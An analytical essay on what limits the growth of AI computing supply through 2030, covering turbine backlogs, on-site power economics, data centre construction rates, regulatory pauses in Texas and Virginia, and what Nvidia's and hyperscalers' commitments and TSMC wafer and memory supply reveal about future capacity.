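GE Vernova (2025) told investors in December 2025 that its turbine output would reach 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its firm orders and reserved production slots totalled 83 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to its results, or about four years of output at that rate. A quarter later the total was roughly 100 gigawatts and customers were booking slots into 2030 and 2031, according to *GE Vernova Posts Strong Quarter as AI Demand Locks Up Turbine Capacity*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. A new buyer can expect to wait about five years unless some of those ahead drop out. Some could,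 because about half the total in December was slot reservations rather than firm orders.

The wait for turbines is the best evidence that power could cap AI compute. Turbine makers would have to expand a great deal to shorten it, and many of their customers are ordinary utilities. Dwarkesh Patel, drawing on SemiAnalysis's work, put the three turbine makers' potential output at 60 gigawatts a year. If AI got half of that, the turbines would support about 24 gigawatts of IT power, slightly more than the United States alone was due to add in 2026.

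But data centres are growing much faster than new gas plants are opening. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, listed 6.3 gigawatts of new gas capacity that developers planned to open in 2026. Even if data centres took all of it, they would need about 18 to 20 gigawatts from other sources. If Patel's figure for 2026 is even roughly right, most of that year's growth can't have depended on new large gas plants.

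### What it costs to go round the queue

Patel lists many alternatives. Companies can turn aircraft engines into small turbines, or burn gas in piston engines, which about ten manufacturers make. Nebius, a cloud company, is running ship engines at a data centre in New Jersey that it built for Microsoft. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells and can expand production quickly. Solar panels with batteries also work. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-fuelled equipment alone. Patel expects about half of the capacity added towards the end of the decade to be behind the meter.

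The reason buyers accept the extra cost is that electricity is a small part of what a chip costs to run. Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour, spread over five years. If the price of power doubles, this rises to $1.50. Power must therefore account for 10 cents of the original figure and everything else for $1.30, so with power at *k* times its original price,

hourly cost = $1.30 + $0.10*k*.

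Doubling the price of power adds only 7% to the hourly cost of an H100, and tripling it brings that cost to $1.60. Patel has seen AI companies agree to rent H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour. An owner charging that rate wouldn't lose money unless power cost more than 11 times as much.

His figure of 10 cents an hour looks about right. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 10 cents an hour implies about 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly ordinary industrial price. He also says buyers could pay as much as $3,500 per kilowatt for generating equipment, against $1,500 for combined-cycle gas plants. For 1.5 kilowatts, the difference is $3,000, or about 7 cents an hour over five years.

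Paying double for power adds about $4,400 per chip over five years. An idle H100 wastes $1.30 an hour, so it loses that much in four to five months. If a grid connection would arrive more than five months after the chips, the owner does better to pay double for on-site power from the start. The higher price could matter more if chips got much cheaper. Patel thinks energy might then grow to 30% of the cost of a cluster, so doubling the price of power would add 30% to the total.

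This evidence shows that buyers are willing to pay, but not that manufacturers can deliver enough equipment. On delivery, Patel's case is much stronger for the next few years than for 2030. At a rough guess, today's N3 output could support 33 gigawatts of chips a year. Those chips need about 40 to 43 gigawatts of supply, so on-site generation would have to provide some 20 gigawatts a year to cover half. Patel says data centres have ordered "hundreds of gigawatts" of generating equipment. Even 200 gigawatts, delivered evenly over five years, would come to 40 a year.

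If chipmakers instead reached Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts in 2030, the chips would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of supply. Generating half of that on site would require at least 120 gigawatts of new capacity in one year, which is three times the earlier figure of 40 gigawatts and twice the output of the three large turbine makers. The makers of engines and fuel cells have several years to expand, and Patel is confident that they will, but the orders he describes are not enough by themselves.

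Patel also thinks the existing grid could supply far more data centres than it does. Utilities size it for the hottest days of the year, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. With enough batteries and seldom-used gas plants to cover the peaks, he estimates, data centres could use another 20% of the roughly 1,000-gigawatt grid, or 200 gigawatts. ERCOT uses the same spare capacity when it offers early access to sites that accept power cuts, and a site with its own batteries or generators could take the offer and keep its servers running. But the 200 gigawatts is a one-off gain that would be used up in less than a year at the 2030 ceiling. It also helps only where local lines can carry the power, and Patel concedes that the regulation is difficult.

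### Colossus, Abilene and Hyperion

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that lead times would soon slow the growth of compute, because bigger projects take longer. It estimated lead times of one to two years for a typical data centre, one to three for a very large one, and two to three for a very large power plant. It also estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors like to see returns from one project before they fund the next, so each extra year of construction also delays the following round. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the existing trend implied.

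The first Colossus cluster, which xAI built in Memphis in 2024, is the usual counterexample. The company got more than 100,000 H100s running in 122 days, but it started with an idle appliance factory that had gas and water lines close by, and Musk brought in gas generators instead of waiting for the grid. The 122 days therefore measure how quickly a company can fit out an existing building. The project also shows that a grid queue need not delay a site of this size.

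The campus Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is closer to an ordinary large project. Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began, and was still building in March 2026. Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, is slower. Epoch AI expected it to take four to five years to pass 1.5 gigawatts, which it would do in late 2029 or 2030.

These times suggest that larger sites are much slower, as Epoch AI argued. Dividing the size by the time gives a different picture.

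| Site | Approximate power | Time | Average added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first cluster | 150 MW (100,000 H100s at 1.5 kW) | 4 months | 37 MW |
| Abilene | 1,200 MW | 24 months (planned) | 50 MW |
| Hyperion | 1,500 MW | 48–60 months (expected) | 25–31 MW |

The largest project takes at least 12 times as long to complete as the smallest but adds power at a broadly similar rate. Developers open big campuses one building at a time, so compute can come into use long before the campus is complete. A forecast of total supply depends more on how many sites are under construction at once than on when Hyperion will be finished. If each site adds 25 to 50 megawatts a month, adding 25 gigawatts a year takes roughly 40 to 80 sites.

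Epoch AI's lead-time argument may still hold for a single company that wants one enormous cluster. But it has not been a good forecast of total supply so far, since Epoch's own counts show AI chip deliveries still growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Labour could become a more serious limit than electricity. Abilene had about 5,000 workers at its peak. Dwarkesh Patel scaled this up to 400,000 workers for 100 gigawatts, compared with a guess of 800,000 electricians in the whole country. His figure is too low if the industry wants to add 100 gigawatts every year, because two-year projects would put 200 gigawatts under construction at any time, requiring about 800,000 workers if every site were at peak staffing. The same calculation at the 2026 rate of additions gives about 200,000 workers, which seems manageable.

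Dylan Patel agrees that labour is a huge constraint. He expects builders to ease it by having factories in Asia assemble large sections of a data centre, including the power, cooling and cabling, so that fewer people have to work on site. He adds that companies that adopt such methods early may also face delays.

### Late buildings and paused connections

Patel said in March 2026 that Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had data centre delays, and that in some cases cloud companies had less capacity to sell than they had promised, though he didn't say how much less. He also said that some cloud companies take six months to get chips working after receiving them, while others need far less. That variation is large compared with the three months or so that Epoch AI allows for this step.

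ERCOT's figures give a rough idea of how much capacity is waiting at the last step. In April, sites that had permission to draw power but were not yet operating came to 3.2 gigawatts, about a third of all the load ERCOT had approved. Some may have received permission only recently, so this is an upper limit on how much was late. The figure of 5.9 gigawatts for operating load also overstates how much the sites draw at once, because it adds up the highest demand each site has ever reached, and the sites reached those peaks at different times (ERCOT, *Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026).

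Governments can cause delays that don't appear in construction schedules. In March, Patel recommended Texas because developers could skip much of the red tape there. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data centre connections to the ERCOT grid until the state had checked the projects' owners, water use, generation plans and effects on local communities. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre load (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, POWER magazine).

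The damage so far looks smaller than that. *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* (Inside Climate News) reports that the first group of projects can't move forward until mid-December, about four months after they were originally due to be classified. But The Texas Lawbook reported that the pause had not yet moved the April 2027 date for study results. If ERCOT keeps to that date, most of the 49.8 gigawatts may lose little time, since the allocations only begin in 2028. The audit could also leave forecasters with worse information, since *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that it may affect ERCOT's next long-term load forecast.

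A month after Texas halted new data centre permits, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline that ran beside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The county has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. A pause on applications hardly affects capacity in 2027, because sites due by then already have their permits. It can affect capacity in 2029, but developers have time to go elsewhere.

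### How long the limit lasts

As of December 2026, power and buildings limit the supply of AI compute for the next one to two years. A typical new data centre started now opens between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, and no amount of spending will open many large new sites sooner. A few companies may build faster, as xAI did in Memphis, if they can find an empty building with a gas line. Owners of existing sites can also add a lot of compute without more power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, although they lose the compute the old chips provided.

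After that, power mainly raises the cost of AI compute rather than limiting its supply. Turbines and new grid generators have five-year waits, but a data centre can open without either if its owner pays for smaller equipment, and the cost example shows why owners would. A 2031 turbine slot therefore does not limit AI compute in 2029. Power could become a limit again by 2030 if chip output comes near the EUV ceiling, because on-site generation and skilled labour would both have to grow several times over.

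Over the next few years, power makes forecasts less accurate mainly by delaying sites. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay at every site would cut the compute switched on in a given period by 37%, well outside the 1.25 standard. If only a third of sites are six months late, the shortfall is about 12%. It could be smaller still, because a company can often send chips meant for a late building to one that is ready.

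## What orders, deposits and construction reveal about future supply

The argument for predictability assumes that outsiders can observe companies' commitments and that companies mostly carry them out. The largest buyers disclosed trillions of dollars of future spending in 2026, so outsiders can observe a lot. But these totals include both binding contracts and ones that buyers can exit, and some of the payments run for 30 years.

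### Which commitments are hardest to reverse

One way to judge a commitment is by what the company would lose if it backed out. A buyer that backs out of a non-cancellable wafer order still owes the full price. A company that abandons a half-built data centre loses what it has spent so far, and one that gives up a turbine slot may lose only its deposit. The table lists commitments from hardest to easiest to reverse. The order in the middle is a judgement, because companies rarely publish their contract terms.

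| Commitment | What it reveals | How far ahead | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable wafer orders | Which chips TSMC will make, and for whom | About a year | Filings give totals; only suppliers and their contacts know the details |
| Prepaid or long-term memory contracts | How much memory one buyer can count on | About three years | Filings, and supplier contacts some months earlier |
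| Fabs and data centres under construction | Location, size and rough opening date | One to three years | Anyone with satellite images and permits |
| Signed leases | Buildings and power, without the chips | Up to about six years before the lease starts | Filings, usually as a single total |
| Orders for chipmaking tools | How much fab capacity can open | One to four years | Toolmakers publish totals, rarely with buyers' names |
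| Turbine deposits | Power for later sites | Two to five years | Turbine makers publish totals |
| Power contracts | Where large sites may open | Often to 2030 | Utilities publish totals |
| Framework deals between AI companies and clouds | Who expects to use the compute | Five years or more | Press releases and some filings |
| Announcements | What a company would like to do | Any distance | Everyone |

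A lease could rank higher or lower depending on the tenant. A landlord can expect Meta to pay rent for 20 years, while a start-up's ability to pay may depend on its next funding round.

Construction is easy to check but can begin only shortly before new supply arrives. Patel says that a data centre takes less than a year to build and that Amazon has built one in eight months. Satellite images of a fast builder's site may therefore give only a few months' warning, whereas a fab is visible for two years or more before it opens.

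Deals between AI companies and cloud companies mainly determine who gets the chips. Most of OpenAI's compute is on five-year contracts, according to Patel, but TSMC makes the same number of chips whether OpenAI or Anthropic rents them. These deals affect total supply indirectly, by helping those cloud companies borrow money to build.

The firmest commitments generally cover the shortest periods. Long-term memory contracts are an exception, and they are the main reason Nvidia's commitments have grown so quickly.

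### Nvidia's order book

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows when the company's $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments fall due. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2028 covers roughly February 2027 to January 2028. The last column compares the commitments with Nvidia's cost of supplying the products it sold in the quarter to July 2026, which was $24.1 billion, or about $8 billion a month.

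| Period | Commitments at 26 July 2026 | Average per month | Share of the July quarter's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion | $15.3 billion | 191% |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $7.3 billion | 90% |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $7.3 billion | 91% |
| Fiscal 2030 | $6 billion | $0.5 billion | 6% |
| Later | $6 billion | | |

For the first six months, Nvidia had ordered nearly twice as much as it was using in July 2026, presumably because it expected to grow and buys parts well before it sells the finished product. For the next two years, it had ordered about nine tenths of its July rate of use. If prices stayed the same and Nvidia had ordered every part in the right proportion, it could keep production close to its mid-2026 level until January 2029 without placing another order.

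That is a low floor for a fast-growing industry. If Nvidia's costs in fiscal 2028 average twice the July rate, these orders cover 45% of them. If costs double again the following year, the orders cover 23%. The 1.25 standard requires the floor to be at least 64% of the upper estimate, so orders alone don't give a tight enough forecast even for fiscal 2028.

Nvidia also hasn't ordered every part in the right proportion. Its commitments rose by $160 billion between April and July, mainly because of memory. 정 (2026) reported in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* that most of the $279 billion came from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. These contracts are good evidence of what Nvidia hopes to build, since it has little use for memory without processors. But it also needs wafers and packaging, and it probably still has to order most of those for 2028.

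Some of the increase may also reflect higher prices. In March, Patel expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again. If the price doubles, a $160 billion contract buys half as much memory. Nvidia doesn't publish the quantities or say how much of the memory is HBM.

Nvidia's supply commitments grew nearly eightfold in about a year, while its quarterly revenue roughly doubled. The commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025. Three months later they were $95.2 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported $390 billion in November 2026, or $540 billion including commitments to customers.

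Longer contracts explain part of the difference. In October 2025, Nvidia expected to pay substantially all of its $50.3 billion in commitments within 15 months. In July 2026, it had about $157 billion due within 15 months, assuming that the fiscal 2028 payments are spread evenly. Commitments due within 15 months had therefore roughly tripled, while total commitments had grown 5.5-fold.

A contract that names a factory and a date is more useful for forecasting supply than a total in dollars. Nvidia announced on 17 November that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit, would expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus expects to begin production in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the extra capacity in the third quarter of 2028. If the announcement means that the reserved capacity will reach 3.5 times today's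 level, it will roughly double each year. Nvidia also buys substrates from Samsung Electro-Mechanics, so Kinsus may just be gaining a larger share of Nvidia's orders. Still, the announcement gives outsiders a physical quantity and a date almost two years ahead.

### Why trillions of dollars don't tell you next year's compute

IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) reports Bloomberg's October count of more than $3 trillion in future spending by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that haven't started, and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases. Alphabet has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed over $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that haven't started, with payments lasting up to 30 years.

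Some of the commitments are unrelated to AI compute, such as Meta's for consumer hardware and Alphabet's and Amazon's for content licences. The figures also go out of date quickly. 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元* reports Bloomberg's July count as nearly $2.4 trillion without Oracle, with $902 billion of that from Alphabet. Leases have grown especially fast. In February, Fortune (2026) cited a Moody's estimate that the same five companies had $662 billion of data centre leases still to begin, about half of Bloomberg's October figure.

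Most lease payments come long after the building opens. Nvidia's July accounts list $45 billion of data centre leases that haven't started, including $20 billion that it expects to pass on to other companies. Only $1 billion of the total falls due before February 2028, and $37 billion falls due after January 2031. Dividing the $45 billion by the price of a data centre would give a large capacity figure, but it wouldn't show when that capacity would open.

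One of Nvidia's deals allows a rough estimate of how much power the leases represent. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to support about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. That is about $25 billion per gigawatt. If the guarantee is close to the full rent, and other companies pay similar rents, $1.3 trillion of leases would cover about 53 gigawatts. But the leases start at different times. The first Ohio buildings are due in fiscal 2029, which begins in February 2028, so this deal adds no capacity in 2027. The guarantee covers only land, power and the building shell. Nvidia says filling the site once would take about 1.5 million of its chips, at a cost of $150 billion to $200 billion.

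Annual capital spending is just as easy to misread as a measure of the capacity added that year. In March, Dwarkesh Patel said that the $600 billion that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would spend in 2026 could rent nearly 50 gigawatts for a year, far more than the companies would add. Dylan Patel replied that much of the money was for later years. A big part of Google's $180 billion, for example, covered turbine deposits for 2028 and 2029, data centre construction for 2027, and down payments on power contracts. Spending in 2025 had also paid for some of the capacity opening in 2026.

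He is right about the timing, but a bigger problem with the comparison is that renting a gigawatt for a year costs $10 billion to $13 billion, while building one costs about $50 billion by Patel's estimate. Building costs more because the owner can use the capacity for several years. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion builds only about 12 gigawatts, even if none of it goes towards later years.

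The number of gigawatts of chips that a given sum buys also changes with each generation. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia earns about $18 billion per gigawatt from Hopper chips (which include the H100), $25 billion from Grace Blackwell and $40 billion from Vera Rubin. A $100 billion order therefore buys about 5.6 gigawatts of Hopper chips or 2.5 gigawatts of Rubin chips, although the Rubin chips do far more computing per watt.

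Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If all of it were rent at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, it would pay for 69 to 90 gigawatt-years, or 14 to 18 gigawatts for five years or 7 to 9 gigawatts for ten. In March, Patel expected Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts at the end of 2026. The commitments could therefore triple Anthropic's compute or increase it by only about half, depending on whether the payments are spread over five years or ten.

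These totals also overlap. Anthropic rents compute from Google and Amazon, which lease buildings and order chips to supply it. Chip designers then order memory for those chips. The same cluster can therefore appear in the commitments of three or four companies, and adding Anthropic's $895 billion to the $3 trillion would count some capacity twice.

### Double ordering

During a shortage, buyers often order more than they need. They place the same order with several suppliers, hoping one will deliver, and cancel the rest when supply improves. Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst at Bernstein, describes this pattern in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. He thinks chip executives' visibility of demand is "precisely zero".

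Rasgon's criticism applies more to demand forecasts than to supply forecasts. TSMC can know how many wafers its fabs can process next year without knowing how many its customers will really want in 2029. During a shortage, duplicate orders lengthen the queue but don't increase production. The risk comes later, if suppliers build new plants to meet orders that customers then cancel.

Suppliers know about this risk. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware that chipmakers remember past busts and worry about having too much capacity. According to Patel, TSMC prefers to give capacity to ordinary server processors before AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for the server processors. He also says TSMC checks whether makers of memory and circuit boards have enough capacity to match Nvidia's wafer orders. A customer that doubles its wafer order to be safe would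 also have to double its orders for those parts to look convincing.

Contract terms also make chip orders a better guide to future supply. Patel says Nvidia secured most of TSMC's N3 capacity partly by signing non-cancellable orders earlier than its rivals. Few companies would order twice as many chips as they need if they couldn't cancel. Double ordering is a much bigger problem in the Texas grid queue, where filing a request costs little.

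### Cancelled and delayed capacity

Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, is the clearest example of firm orders that failed to become usable compute. In April 2025 the US government began requiring export licences for it, and demand collapsed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations it could no longer use, equal to about 26% of its cost of sales for the quarter and 15% for the half-year. Nvidia's binding commitments to suppliers did not ensure that anyone would use the chips.

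Data centre projects are easier to drop. In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe. That is a tenth of the capacity Patel expected American data centres to add in 2026, but the loss in any single year was smaller, because the projects would have opened at different times and Google and Meta took over some of the space.

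Delays seem to be more common than cancellations. Many cloud companies had construction delays in early 2026. The Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts, equal to about a quarter of the capacity that could join ERCOT's Batch Zero, although little of that was due before 2028.

There seems to be no public figure for the share of AI capacity that companies have cancelled or delayed. The known cases come to between a tenth and a quarter of very different totals, so they shouldn't be averaged, but they do suggest a reasonable discount. The 1.25 standard allows a 20% shortfall, so a forecaster who ignores cancellations could still be within the margin in a normal year. A forecaster who also ignores delays probably won't be.

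### When a buyer can't pay

Some deals depend on money that the buyer doesn't have yet. Patel says that for about four months suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, and changed their minds once it had raised enough money. The contracts it had already signed also became more reliable, but their terms hadn't changed, so an outsider who ranked them only by those terms would have missed the improvement.

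Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company now guarantees to pay for a minimum part of some smaller cloud customers' data centre capacity, which satisfies their banks (Fortune, 2026). In return, Nvidia takes a share of the customers' rental income. This makes the data centres more likely to open, but it also makes more of them depend on Nvidia. The Ohio guarantee takes effect in stages, partly as buildings become ready, so it doesn't protect anyone against late construction.

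Kress also argues that other customers can use the hardware if one changes its plans. This has worked so far. When one of Google's or Amazon's chips fell a couple of quarters behind, Nvidia was asking TSMC for more capacity. A cancelled order is therefore weak evidence about total supply as long as other buyers are waiting. But if most buyers cut back at once, nobody will take the chips, and even a firm order may be worth renegotiating.

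### Skill or private data

When Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel how many gigawatts Google would have at the end of 2027, he answered, "Buy my data." Dylan Patel's company, SemiAnalysis, tracks data centres and supplier orders and sells the results. It is therefore unclear whether specialists forecast supply well because they understand the industry or because they have data that others don't.

Private data gives people who have it a head start. In March 2026 Patel said that Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. The public could see the effect about five months later, in August, when Nvidia published its commitments by year. If supply is growing 2.5-fold a year, it grows by nearly half in five months. Patel also says that his company saw planned production of Google's TPUs rise several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025. An outsider would struggle to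 spot a change like that in company filings, because they combine so many products.

But supplier contacts can reveal only what companies have already decided. Patel's contacts didn't help him predict how far ASML would raise its production plans between March and October. Suppliers have the best data on their own orders, yet Patel says they keep telling him his forecasts are too high, then accept them once they come true and dispute the next year's. He isn't a neutral source on his own record, but if he is right, judgement about demand has mattered more than access to order data.

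Access to private information about orders and construction probably matters most for the next year or so, when the main unknowns are which chips TSMC is making and which buildings are late. It should matter much less for 2029 and beyond. In July 2026 even Nvidia had only $6 billion of supply commitments for the fiscal year starting in February 2029, less than it spends in a month, so there were few orders to know about.

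## Which constraint binds, how far supply can stretch, and the horizon that follows

Nvidia's memory contracts will add to AI compute only if TSMC has the wafers and packaging lines to match them and data centres have power for the finished chips. To turn orders and construction schedules into a forecast, you need to know which input will run out first, how much more of it buyers could find at short notice, and how much compute each unit of it yields.

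### The minimum rule

Let *L*, *H*, *P* and *S* be the leading-edge wafers, HBM, packaging capacity and powered data centre space available to AI in a year. Let *l*, *h*, *p* and *s* be the amount of each that one chip uses. The number of chips that can enter service is then

min(*L*/*l*, *H*/*h*, *P*/*p*, *S*/*s*).

The same rule applies when capacity is measured in gigawatts. Suppose AI companies can get 1.65 million N3 wafers, 4.25 million DRAM wafers, packaging for 28 gigawatts of chips and powered space for 32. A gigawatt of Rubin takes 55,000 N3 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, so the N3 wafers would support 30 gigawatts and the DRAM wafers 25. Memory therefore limits output to 25 gigawatts, and another N3 fab would not raise it. If memory supply rose by 20%, output would rise by only 12%, to 28 gigawatts, because packaging would then be the limit.

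The rule is exact only when everyone makes the same chip and nobody holds inventory. In practice, designers can favour chips that use less of whatever is scarce, and Nvidia seems to buy HBM well before it needs it. Misidentifying the scarcest input also matters less when the inputs would support similar amounts of compute. If all four would support between 25 and 27 gigawatts, a forecaster who picks the wrong one is off by 8% at most.

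### How Epoch AI estimates who uses what

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's supply of each chip component went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Suppliers don't publish these shares, so Epoch AI estimated total supply and the four designers' use separately, then divided use by supply.

For use, it starts from the number of chips each designer sold. Epoch AI's methodology moves these sales back to the time when the plants used the components, which it puts at about 10 weeks before sale for finished logic wafers and 8 weeks for HBM and packaging. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, and then converts chips into wafers:

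logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer if every die worked × share of dies that work × share of packages that work).

The formula includes packaging failures because they ruin good dies. They also ruin the attached high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Epoch AI makes the same correction for it.

Total supply needs a different method for each component:

- For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from N3 and N5 wafers by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up on the assumption that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity. N3 revenue of $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, at $20,000 a wafer, gives 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis's estimate was 385,000.
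- For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between industry reports of year-end capacity, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 65,000–75,000 in 2025.
- For HBM, it divides one memory maker's HBM revenue by that maker's share of the market. It measures HBM in dollars, so errors in the assumed price per gigabyte carry through to the shares.

According to the methodology, the four designers accounted for 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic in 2025. Epoch AI's first estimates were slightly higher, at over 90% for CoWoS and HBM and about 12% for logic, but the gap between logic and the other two is far too large for the revisions to matter.

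The quarterly figures show the constraint moving from packaging to HBM. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% in early 2025, then 83–86% for the rest of the year as TSMC added lines. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because American export controls shut out Chinese buyers and left more HBM for everyone else.

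A high share doesn't prove that an input was the binding constraint. The unassigned 14–17% of CoWoS could be idle lines, error, or chips from designers Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. Epoch AI also trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones. The direction of the change is still believable, because the memory makers reported that they had sold out.

### Why N3 wafers ran short in 2026

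The shares for 2025 were a poor guide to 2026. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report from March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) named N3 wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI chips, possibly the biggest. Less than a year earlier, Dean had judged wafers very unlikely to limit production.

The cause was that Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to N3 in 2026, where AMD already was. Nvidia's new server processors and network switches also use N3. Before 2026, most AI chips used the older N5 family, and phones and PCs had used most N3 wafers since 2023. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026. AI clearly went from a minor use of TSMC's best available process to the main one, although this estimate is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which covers N3 and N5 together.

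TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom, which began in late 2022. Its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. The company also usually stopped adding capacity once a process reached its target size. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC departed from this practice in April, when Wei announced new N3 fabs.

Someone who knew the chip designers' plans could have foreseen all of this, since a new chip takes a year or more to design. Even so, informed outsiders disagreed at the time about which constraint was binding. In May, Epoch AI still described memory as the bottleneck. In July, Wei blamed packaging. By September, N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

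These accounts conflict less than they seem to. TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, because packaging lines without wafers would waste money. When suppliers plan this way, each input supports a similar amount of compute, and several can look like the bottleneck at once. The claim that outsiders can identify the binding constraint is therefore too strong, but a forecast that picks the wrong one can still be about right as long as the inputs stay balanced.

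### Taking wafers from phones

Buyers don't have to wait for a new fab if other customers give up wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculated what AI companies could make with some of them.

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | N3 wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s | Approximate power, if Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 GW |
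| 25% | 109,250 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 GW |

The last column uses 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. Rounding explains why five times as many wafers appear to give seven times as many Rubin chips. At 6.4 chips per wafer, 5% gives 0.14 million chips. Nvidia estimates that its 4.25-gigawatt Ohio site needs 1.5 million chips, which also works out at 6.4 chips per N3 wafer.

Moving a quarter of all phone wafers would add only a modest two gigawatts. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, and says it has over 70% of AI data centres. If it also accounts for 70% of the additions, the world would add about 29 gigawatts that year, and the moved wafers would increase that by about 7%. The chips would also need HBM and packaging, which were in short supply.

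Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of N3 to reach 86% in 2027, which would make the reserve much smaller. At a 60% share, AI companies could increase their wafers by at most two thirds by taking all of everyone else's (40 ÷ 60). At 86%, they could gain at most 16% (14 ÷ 86). Taking a quarter of other customers' wafers would add 17% in the first case and 4% in the second. These percentages don't depend on TSMC's total capacity.

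N2 will partly refill the reserve. Patel says Apple has most of N2 in 2026 and will still have close to half in 2027, after which its share falls sharply. To use Apple's N2 wafers, an AI company needs a chip designed for N2, and Patel puts those designs more than a year out. He also doubts that TSMC would drop Apple, and thinks it is more likely to trim Apple's orders, which Apple has traditionally padded by about 10%.

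### More output from existing plants

TSMC has done more for N3 supply by getting more output from its existing fabs than phone makers could by giving up a quarter of their wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, and to move some process steps to other fabs. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, a JPMorgan note estimated that converting lines from N4, a version of N5, would add about 25,000 N3 wafers a month, and that using idle lines from older processes for the later steps would add another 5,000 to 10,000.

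That would account for all of the growth in 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports that N3 output was nearly 150,000 wafers a month in the first half of the year and could reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter, two to three months sooner than the market expected. The extra 30,000 a month would come from upgrades rather than a new N3 fab, and is enough for 6.5 gigawatts of Rubin a year. JPMorgan also expected TSMC's second Arizona fab to add 10,000 wafers a month by early 2027, but that fab isn't due to start production until the third quarter.

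The net gain is smaller than 6.5 gigawatts, though, because some of the converted lines could otherwise have made AI chips. Nvidia makes Blackwell on a version of N4, and Blackwell was still outselling Rubin in 2026.

Packaging can draw on more suppliers. TSMC's customers can send CoWoS work to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200 chips meant for China. Amazon and Google have begun to use Intel's EMIB packaging for some of their chips. Nobody has published how much capacity these alternatives add.

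### Memory from phones and PCs

Memory looks like the largest reserve because consumer devices use more than half of all DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% drop in consumer device shipments would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of the HBM that AI needed in 2026.

But HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times with the HBM4 generation that Rubin uses. The freed wafers would therefore make only 20–27% more HBM. If shipments fell by 10%, the gain would be about 8–11%, and Chiam and colleagues think memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10–15%.

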